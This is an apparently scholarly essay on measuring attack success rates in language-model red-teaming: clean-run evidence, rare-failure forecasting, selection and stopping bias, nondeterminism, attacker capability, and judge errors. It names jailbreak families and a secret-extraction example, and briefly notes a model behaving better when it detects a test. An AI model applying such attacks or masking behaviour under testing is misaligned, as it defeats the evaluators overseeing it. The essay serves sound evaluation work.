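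Λ₀ = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run on all 520 is about fourteen times as likely from the acceptable model as from the elevated one (a ratio of 0.07). If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean run barely shifts the odds. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

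The required ratio depends on the stakes. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

I think this part is sound, and Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and decades old. But the harm rates are assumptions, so the calculation shows what a benchmark of a given size could establish, not any model's actual rate.

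Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For 520 prompts this happens above a harm rate of about 0.13%, and at 1% the clean result is 1.4 times as strong. At 1%, however, both results are evidence for safety. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and an acceptable model with a 0.5% rate should produce between two and three, so a single harmful output favours the acceptable model by a factor of about seven. Kaur notes that a single harmful output counts against the model only below about 0.27%, which is twice the rate at which the clean result becomes stronger. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that still counts against the model only between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At any rate, one reproduced failure still proves that the model can produce harmful output, which Kaur treats separately.

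Prompts in a benchmark are often variants of a few templates, which makes the effective sample smaller than it looks. In Kaur's illustration, groups of ten prompts with a modest within-group correlation of 0.1 reduce 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. Sampling several replies per prompt can also make a failure rate ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four failures among 328 held-out prompts, but the testers sampled five replies to each prompt. The failure rate per prompt is about 1.2%. The rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of bad replies among the 1,640.

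For adaptive red-teaming, Kaur treats the whole campaign as the unit and replaces the two harm rates with the rates at which such a campaign breaks a model with the fault and an acceptable model. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign divides the odds of a fault by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together divide the odds by slightly less than nine. A campaign that breaks nearly everything has a high ASR, but its rare failures provide little evidence about the model.

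The values are illustrative, and estimating real ones takes many test campaigns. To measure the 90%, testers need a model known to have the fault. If five campaigns out of five succeed against it, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 55%. At 55%, a failed campaign halves the odds that the model under test has the fault, instead of dividing them by nine. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row. The other rate is harder to measure, as Kaur concedes, because it needs a model known to be acceptable. And if the model under test behaves better when it detects a test, the success rate from the reference model will overstate the chance of finding the fault.

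### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer who knew how risk varies across queries could predict the worst case with a formula from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). If a share F of queries has a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. But when no query in the evaluation set exceeds the threshold, the obvious estimate of F is 1, so the predicted chance is zero however large n is.

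Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get past this by extending the trend in the riskiest queries. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance p that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that got a refusal in testing may still have a p of 0.1%, so there is something to measure even when nothing went wrong. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest:

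log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

In a set of 1,000 queries, the top score is the one that roughly one query in 1,000 would reach. The line then gives the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed.

To check the method, they generated large pools of queries asking for instructions to make dangerous substances, then used a small set to forecast the worst query in a large one. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all set sizes that figure was 72%, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that fell outside a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

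Most of these checks used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute with access to the model's output probabilities. Outside testers often lack that access and have to sample replies. In a smaller experiment of this kind, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The researchers never extrapolated beyond three orders of magnitude.

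Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 and was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

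They trace such errors partly to tails that aren't straight and partly to rare kinds of input, and the second cause bears directly on red-teaming. In one experiment a model had to keep a password secret, much like the hotel assistant, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against it. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The worst query then belonged to a kind missing from the sample, and no way of fitting the line to the other prompts would have helped. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures follow the trend, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three.

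Another option is to search for rare failures while estimating how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that red-teaming finds extreme failures by moving towards prompts that produce them, so it doesn't show how likely those failures are. They start from a fixed random distribution of prompts, keep the worst fraction, generate more prompts like those, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, and half the prompts in the final set fail, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied greatly with the prompt distribution, and the researchers say the estimates don't show how often users would see the behaviour.

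### The best prompt out of a hundred

Successful searches can mislead too. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts against the hotel assistant, 20 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. A given prompt has only about a 1.1% chance of succeeding six or more times, but there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 100 will. The tester would then have a "best" prompt with a measured success rate of 30% or more, at least three times its true rate.

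The tester was right to pick the best prompt, since an attacker would do the same, but should not have reported its rate from the data used to pick it. Another 100 attempts with the chosen prompt would give about 10%. When prompts do differ, the winner will usually be better than average, and fresh attempts show by how much. If the tester skips this step and the developer later measures 10% on a new version, the developer may mistake the drop from the reported rate for an improvement.

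For attacks tuned on a set of goals, the fresh sample also has to use new goals, like the tasks that CAISI's team held back. Reporting only the best variant of an attack also leaves out what the others achieved. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the best variant with the combined coverage of all variants, across two attack families and three target models, and found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points. The best variant's rate can therefore overstate how well that variant will do next time and understate what an attacker could do with the full set.

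### Stopping when the data look good enough

Using the results so far to decide whether to continue testing causes a similar bias. Suppose a tester compares two equally secure assistants, runs a standard 5% significance test after every 100 conversations up to 500, and stops at the first significant difference. The chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites this inflation as the reason to use anytime-valid tests, which keep the false-alarm rate within its set limit whenever the tester stops.

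One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The tester starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that the assistants are equally secure, at odds that would be fair if it were true. In a fair game, a player who can't go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning £1 into £20. So a tester who rejects the hypothesis only on reaching £20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however they decide when to stop. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of how well models read price charts, uses this type of test because runs through a paid interface often end early, when the budget runs out or the provider retires a model.

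*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for benchmark scores with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to stop sampling as soon as a model's error rate is clearly above or below a limit. These intervals are wider than those from a fixed-size test. After 300 clean attempts, one common type of confidence sequence gives an upper limit of 2.9%, compared with 1% from the formula for clean records.

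*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian approach to end an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. It warns that the decision to stop may be invalid if the tester chooses test items adaptively or the model changes during the evaluation. Adaptive red-teaming chooses items this way, so anyone who wants to use the Bayesian approach with it should treat each complete search as one trial and start the next from scratch.

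Pre-registration is a simpler safeguard. Kaur proposes that evaluators publish the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before anyone decides on release. Without such a plan, a tester could dismiss each success as a fluke, restart the count, and stop after 300 failed attempts in a row. Any assistant that sometimes refuses will eventually pass this test, and its last 300 attempts will look the same as a test with no successes at all.

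## Why do two runs of the same search give different results?

The hotel tester searched for fifty secrets and got twenty of them, each within ten attempts. The next morning, the tester ran the search again with the same budget, stopping rule and model names, and got sixteen. Chance alone could explain the difference. If each secret has a 40% chance of coming out in any one search, two runs will differ by four or more secrets nearly half the time.

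The spread depends on how difficulty varies between goals. If qᵢ is the chance that a complete search meets goal i, and the searches for different goals are independent, the number of goals met varies from run to run with a standard deviation of:

√( Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) )

If a search has an independent 40% chance of extracting each of fifty secrets, it extracts twenty on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If instead it always extracts twelve secrets, extracts each of sixteen others half the time, and never extracts the remaining twenty-two, the average is still twenty, but the standard deviation falls to 2 because only those sixteen vary between runs.

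### Sampling by the target and the attacker

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and at any temperature above 0 the software picks one partly at random.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary. They put 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 open-weight models, drew ten replies to each at a temperature of 0.6, and had a judge score every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For most prompts, all ten replies got the same score. For about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75. For nearly one in five, the replies included both a 0 and a 1, so a tester who drew only one reply could record either a complete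 failure or a complete success. Some of the spread may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, because the measurement doesn't separate its variation from the target model's.

To allow for this variation, Angell and colleagues report both the mean and the highest score over the ten replies to each prompt. The mean estimates the expected score of a single attempt, while the highest is a best-of-10 result.

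The attacker model samples its words too. Fixing its seed makes its first attempt the same in both runs, but every later attempt depends on replies that the target may word differently in the second run.

On the tester's own machine, setting a seed for each model makes its sampling repeatable, as long as the model computes the same probabilities each time.

### Random choices in the search program

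The program that runs the search makes random choices, such as which characters to change in a request or which earlier successes to show the attacker model. The tester controls this program, so using the same seed should produce the same choices in every run. The choices can still differ if the program works on many goals in parallel and takes all its random numbers from one stream, because the order in which replies arrive then determines which goal gets which numbers. A search that stops early also shifts the numbers for every goal after it. The tester can avoid both problems by giving each goal its own stream, with a seed computed from the run's seed and the goal's number.

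A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but not necessarily typical. A tester who always uses seed 7 might get twenty secrets every time and conclude that the rate is 40%, when most other seeds would give fifteen. Publishing the highest result from several seeds biases the estimate upward, as does choosing the best of a hundred prompts and reporting its score on the data used to choose it.

### Why temperature 0 does not give identical replies

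At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the seed has no effect, but in practice the replies still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

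Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause of the differences is not parallel hardware, which many engineers blame because it finishes thousands of calculations in an unpredictable order. The calculation that turns a prompt into token probabilities generally avoids the operations in which that order matters, and multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same answer every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same replies.

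To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size, which an individual user can't control, rises and falls with demand. The software splits long sums between processor cores differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and so the rounding. Server load can therefore change a reply, even though no information passes between users.

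The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. When two tokens are almost tied, though, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the text diverges from there. Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

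The lab then rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The fix made the server slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work to offer deterministic replies in SGLang, another program for serving models. Evaluators who run open-weight models themselves can therefore get exact reruns if they accept the slower speed, although a different processor or software version may still change the computed numbers.

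I expect this to affect attack success rates (ASRs) less than ordinary sampling does. The Feynman request involved no refusal, and I see no obvious reason why rounding would favour the attacker or the target. At a temperature of 0.6, rounding adds a little noise to a process that is already random. It matters more when a checker replays an attack once at temperature 0, gets a refusal, and concludes that the original report was wrong.

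### What providers offer, and what they can change

A tester who reaches a model through a provider's API (the interface through which programs send it requests) depends on the provider for all of this. As of May 2026, OpenAI's technical reference *Create chat completion* lists a seed setting as a beta feature. OpenAI makes a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings but does not guarantee it. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated, but the May reference does not confirm this.

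Each reply also comes with a code called the system fingerprint, which represents the configuration the model runs on. If the code changes between two runs, OpenAI has changed something on its side. OpenAI's 2023 guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, said to expect such changes a few times a year, and warned of a small chance that replies differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same feature on Microsoft's service, adds that replies are generally less repeatable when the request allows longer output. That fits the Feynman experiment, since every extra token is another chance of a near-tie. Tests of agents are therefore likely to be harder to repeat, because their transcripts can run to many thousands of tokens.

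The other control is the model name, which can specify a version. OpenAI used to put dates in its model names, as in GPT-4-0613, so that testers could request a particular version, though Angell and colleagues note that even that version gave varying replies at temperature 0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for its current flagship, says that snapshots let users "lock in a specific version of the model", but the only snapshot it lists is the undated name `gpt-6-astra`. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* also lists only an undated name. OpenAI may well keep the same weights behind these names, but a tester can't tell from the name alone. If the provider replaced the checkpoint or adjusted a safety filter between two runs, the difference would look like chance.

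| Source of variation | Does a seed fix it? | What else the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by the target or attacker model | Yes on the tester's own machine, if the probabilities are identical; best effort through an API | Draw several replies per prompt and repeat the search |
| Random choices in the search program | Yes, if the program draws its numbers in a fixed order | Give each goal its own seed |
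| Rounding differences between batches | No | Use deterministic serving software, for open-weight models |
| Rounding differences between machines or software versions | No | Record the processor and the software version |
| Changes by the provider | No | Record the date, the model name and any fingerprint with every reply |

### How much the attacker model matters

Two teams can run the same search method at the same budget and get very different results because they chose different attacker models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 22 open-weight attackers and 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker ran four existing attack methods on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request, and a judge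 not used in the search scored every reply. Because safety-trained models often refuse to act as attackers, the team first fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals.

To measure general capability, the team used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. An attacker's average ASR over all targets rose almost in a straight line with its own score. More capable targets were harder to break, and success dropped quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. The team expressed the gap between the two models as:

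δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

They then fitted a line for each target, predicting the logit of the ASR from δ. The median line, leaving out some early Llama models that did not fit, was:

logit(ASR) ≈ 1.73 δ − 0.79

For a target that scores 50% on the test, this line gives an ASR of about 9% for an attacker that scores 30%, 31% for one that scores 50%, and 48% for one that scores 60%. The target, the method and the number of attempts are the same in all three cases.

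The line only roughly predicts the result for any one model. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their test scores would predict, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains this. But a curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the results for OpenAI and Google reasoning models that were left out of the fit. The relationship is a correlation across models, and knowledge of academic subjects is probably a proxy for other skills. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science questions than on the science and engineering ones, which the team tentatively links to persuasion.

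The team also varied the judge that gives the attacker feedback during the search. With two fixed attackers, changing this judge hardly affected the best-of-25 rate. A more capable judge was better only at picking the single most promising prompt. The choice of attacker model therefore matters far more than the choice of this judge for a result reported as best-of-25.

A method's success can also come from the attacker model used with it. One of the four methods, which is multi-turn, had done very well in its original paper. Panfilov and colleagues found that it did worse overall than two single-turn methods at equal budgets, and they attributed its earlier success to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. That explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it is indirect because GPT-4 was not among their own attackers.

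The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro, and open-weight models have improved considerably since. If stronger attackers continue to succeed more often, a target that did well in 2025 will do worse against today's attackers even if it hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. A stronger attacker may not do better, however, if it refuses or holds back. In the Bloom comparison, GPT-5 did worst at bringing out the planted trait, although it is a capable model. An evaluator who uses a commercial model as the attacker should check how often it declines to play the part.

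Panfilov and colleagues also extend the line to human red-teamers, treating them as a fixed attacker with a test score of 89.8%, and predict that people will succeed less and less as models improve. I put little weight on this forecast. As the team acknowledges, people learn from one success to the next, while the four automated methods do not. A multiple-choice score is also weak evidence of how well a person attacks a model.

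### When the attacker is retired or private

Providers retire commercial models on a schedule. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a launch date of 8 September 2026 and an end of life no sooner than 8 September 2027. If an evaluator uses the model as an attacker through AWS, others can count on being able to repeat the search there for only about a year after launch.

A saved attack remains an existence proof even if the attacker model that found it is no longer available, because anyone can replay it. A success rate can't be reproduced this way, since a new search with a different attacker model estimates a different quantity. A developer that switched to a stronger attacker between two releases might wrongly report that its new model was less secure, or miss a real improvement.

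If the old target is still available, the developer can run the new attacker on both it and the new model. Comparing the two new results shows the effect of changing the model, and comparing the old target's new result with its earlier one shows the effect of changing the attacker. Without the extra run on the old target, nobody can separate the two effects.

Some attackers were never public, such as an internal model that a developer has trained not to refuse. Outsiders can replay the saved attacks and check the judge's decisions, but they can't verify the success rate. The developer can also run the same search with an open-weight attacker and publish both rates. The second rate will probably be lower, but other teams can check it, and they will still be able to run the search years later. If the open-weight attacker has been fine-tuned, as in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, the developer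 has to keep the modified weights as well as the name of the original model.

### How many complete runs a comparison needs

Suppose a tester runs the whole search three times against each of two assistants. The ASRs are 42%, 47% and 51% for assistant A, and 20%, 24% and 31% for assistant B. Every result for A is higher than every result for B, and the averages are more than 20 points apart.

A permutation test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the two assistants were equally secure. In that case, any three of the six results could equally well have been A's. There are 20 ways to choose three results out of six. The gap is largest in two of them, the split that occurred and its reverse, in which B has the three highest results. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With three runs each, it can't be lower, even if A scored 100% every time and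 B 0%.

| Complete runs per model | Ways to split the results | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Comparing two models at the usual 5% threshold takes at least four runs per model, and four are enough only if the two sets of results don't overlap at all. Comparing five models with one another means ten pairs, and dividing the 5% threshold by ten gives 0.5%, which takes at least six runs per model. A t-test can give a p-value below 0.05 with only three runs per model, but it assumes that the results follow a bell curve, and three runs are far too few to check that.

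These minimums apply only in the best case. The number of runs a real comparison needs depends on the size of the difference and the spread between runs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points, roughly what 100 independent goals would produce if each had a 40% chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the 5% level, a t-test needs about six runs per model. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 17 runs per model, and a 2.5-point difference takes 64. With 100 goals and 20 target calls per goal, 17 runs require 34,000 calls per model.

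Some searches need fewer repeat runs than others. If the program starts from scratch on each goal, a single run over a hundred goals is close to a hundred small trials, and the tester can compare two models goal by goal. But many searches carry something over between goals, such as a library of strategies that worked earlier or a template tuned on the whole set. One lucky discovery early in such a run raises the results for every later goal. The tester should therefore count each complete run as one trial, and adding more goals to a run does not replace a second run.

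Extra runs can't correct for a difference that affects every run of one model. If a tester runs the search six times on assistant A in May and six times on assistant B in September, a stronger attacker checkpoint or a new filter introduced in between will look like a difference between the assistants, and the p-value may be small. Alternating the assistants, with one run of each per day, exposes both to similar conditions. The comparison still applies only to the two models tested, because training assistant A again from a different seed would produce a somewhat different target.

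## How far does the result depend on how success is judged?

Running a search six times on each model doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake in every run. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment showing how large the effects of such mistakes can be. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three judges.

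The simplest judge, a keyword rule, counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Another is a classifier that learned from pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. It gives each reply a risk score, and a score above 0.5 is a success. The last is a general-purpose model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. It decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores:

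(s + c − 2) / 8

A success again needs more than 0.5, so a reply rated 3 and 3 just fails and one rated 3 and 4 passes.

The table gives the percentage of the 150 combinations of request and model that each judge counted as a success.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Revision by an attacker model | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
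| Repeated rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Gradient-based search | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Genetic search | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| None (plain request) | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranks first among the attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under the model judge. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's selection step picked, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone. The classifier isn't simply a stricter version of the keyword rule or a laxer version of the model judge, since it gave the fictional scenarios no successes, while the model judge gave them a 37.3% success rate.

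Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. The 96.0% may accurately measure how often the models did not explicitly refuse, but it is an error to read it as the share of requests on which the attack obtained harmful help.

### Changing the attempts as well

The researchers also varied the number of attempts while keeping the model judge. On Vicuna, the fictional scenario met 32% of goals with one reply per request, and repeated rewriting met 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds. When they allowed the scenario five replies, it rose to 66%, and when they cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, it fell to 16%. The cut to rewriting removed starting points as well as attempts, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from each.

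In the last experiment, Llama 2 answered each of the 50 unmodified requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software used. In the main experiment, it had no successes on these requests under any of the three judges. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. One researcher read the replies without written criteria, estimated a success rate of about 42%, and mostly agreed with the model judge about which replies had succeeded.

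These results support the earlier finding that resampling a plain request is a strong baseline, this time at an ordinary temperature instead of 2.0. The exact figures deserve less trust because the models are small, nobody reran the complete experiment, and nobody checked the model judge against independent human labels. The validation of the original StrongREJECT judge doesn't apply here because that judge used a different model. The paper also doesn't make entirely clear which replies each judge received. A gap of 93 points is far too large to be chance, but attacks a few points apart could easily change order in a second run.

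### How judge errors enter the rate

Suppose a tester draws one reply per goal, and a share α of the replies really meets the success criterion. The judge passes some of these real successes. The share it passes is its true positive rate (TPR). It also passes some of the failures, and that share is its false positive rate (FPR). The reported rate adds the two groups together, as Chouldechova and colleagues show:

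expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A model that never fails still gets a reported rate equal to the FPR.

In their example, two models are equally vulnerable (α = 50%) and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The formula gives the error rates that produce these figures, and the table applies them to 100 replies from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
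|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge passes (of 50) | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge passes (of 50) | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge's errors are mostly missed successes for model A and mostly failures counted as successes for model B. A paper that reported only the judge's accuracy would give readers no reason to doubt the 14-point gap.

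A judge's errors can vary with the model being tested. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that both their rule-based judge and their GPT-4 judge often marked a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another of their comparisons, the rule-based judge gave a lower success rate for Claude Haiku (24%) than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40%), while the model judge reversed the order (64% and 36%). Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that judge error explains HarmBench's finding that the attack success rate falls as replies get longer, since extra text at the end of a harmful reply shouldn't make it harmless.

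A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), and for model B (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), so both come out at 50%. The error rates have to come from a sample of replies that people have labelled. Labelling only one model's replies and using its error rates for every model saves money, but it can make the comparison worse. With model A's error rates, model B would come out at 73%, and the correction would widen the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

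Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this shortcut on exam questions, where the judge decides whether an answer is correct. The denominator, TPR − FPR, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and dividing by a small value magnifies every error. One judge scored 0.38 on this measure for one model's biology answers and 0.09 for another's, which is barely better than guessing. In biology, a comparison that used one model's error rates for both gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends reporting the measure separately for each model, and notes that similar values are necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. In the two-model example above, the measure is 0.6 for both models, but they still can't share error rates.

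*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of their task under pressure. Software checks count the violations that a program can verify, and a model judge reviews only the remaining cases. Because the judge flags too many of these, the paper also reports a corrected rate, but only as a sensitivity check alongside the uncorrected result. This caution seems sensible when the judge's error rates come from a small pilot sample. A tester doesn't need the correction when a program can settle the question completely. In the hotel example, a tester who knows the discount code can search each reply for it.

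### False successes accumulate over attempts

The formula above covers one reply per goal. With a best-of-K rate, the judge scores K replies per goal, and wrongly marking one failed reply as a success is enough to count the goal as met. If these mistakes are independent, the best-of-K formula applies to them too.

A judge that wrongly passes 2% of failed replies adds at most two percentage points to a one-shot success rate. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 87%, even if the model never gives a harmful reply. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge may wrongly pass no more than about one failed reply in 2,000. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that misreads one strange reply will probably misread others like it. The true chance of a false success is therefore usually lower, but it still grows with the number of attempts.

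False successes also distort the success-versus-budget curve. If every goal has some chance of a false success on each attempt, the curve keeps rising towards 100% even if the model's real failure rate levels off at 20%. The 100% that the keyword rule gave in the repeated-request experiment is probably an example.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how many apparent attack successes are real. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, kept only the replies that an automatic judge had marked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these replies (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. One attack, the random-change method, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers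 multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of replies marked harmful by the judge that people also considered harmful.

That correction is rough because it assumes each goal has only one apparent success. If 22% of apparent successes are real and a tester has five independent apparent successes for the same goal, there is a 71% chance that at least one is real. The paper therefore advises testers to collect several apparent successes per goal instead of stopping at the first.

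### When the judge also steers the search

In many adaptive searches, the judge's verdicts determine what the attacker tries next and when it stops. The search then moves towards replies that the judge scores highly, which may only look harmful. If the same judge also produces the final score, replies it wrongly marks as harmful count as successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers some evidence that judges can become less reliable when attacks are optimised against a judge. It compared a gradient-based attack with a variant guided by a judge's scores, and checked how well a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one was 0.64 for the ordinary attack and 0.48 for the judge-guided one, where 0.5 is guessing. People's ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed.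 The JailJudge comparison covers one judge and one target model, so it shows that the problem can arise but is little evidence of how common it is.

Nguyen and colleagues disclose a similar overlap in their own study, in which Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive requests and scored the replies. On Vicuna, it gave the maximum score for all 50 goals, including four for which every reply contained a refusal phrase. These scores may be correct, since the StrongREJECT judge is instructed to ignore disclaimers, but confirming them would require human labels.

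Using an independent judge for the final score removes this source of inflation but can make the rate too low. Suppose the hotel assistant invents a code on the third attempt and the judge inside the search accepts it, so the search stops with seven attempts unused. The final judge rejects the false code and records a failure, although the fourth attempt might have produced the real code. A tester can reduce this error by letting the search continue after an apparent success, up to the stated budget, and sending all the candidates to the final judge.

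### Requiring several judges to agree

*MT-JailBench* rescored its five attacks with three judges taken from earlier papers and counted a success only if all three agreed. The table shows, at the original budgets, the percentage of goals each attack met according to its own judge and the percentage that all three judges confirmed.

| What the attack does | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
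|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one strategy, writing each turn after seeing the last reply | 74.2 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 19.0 |
| Follows one strategy, with turns planned beforehand | 86.8 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 12.0 |
| Backtracks repeatedly when a conversation stalls | 92.5 | 49.1 | 81.1 | 20.8 |
| Restarts with a different strategy | 87.9 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 37.7 |
| Switches between several planned conversations | 64.8 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 25.8 |

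The attack that backtracks had the highest success rate on both models when scored by its own judge, but the attack that restarts had the highest rate when all three judges had to agree. The two attacks whose rates fell most had used yes-or-no judges, while the other three had used a five-point harm scale. When the researchers also imposed the smaller budget, the first attack in the table did best on three of the four target models.

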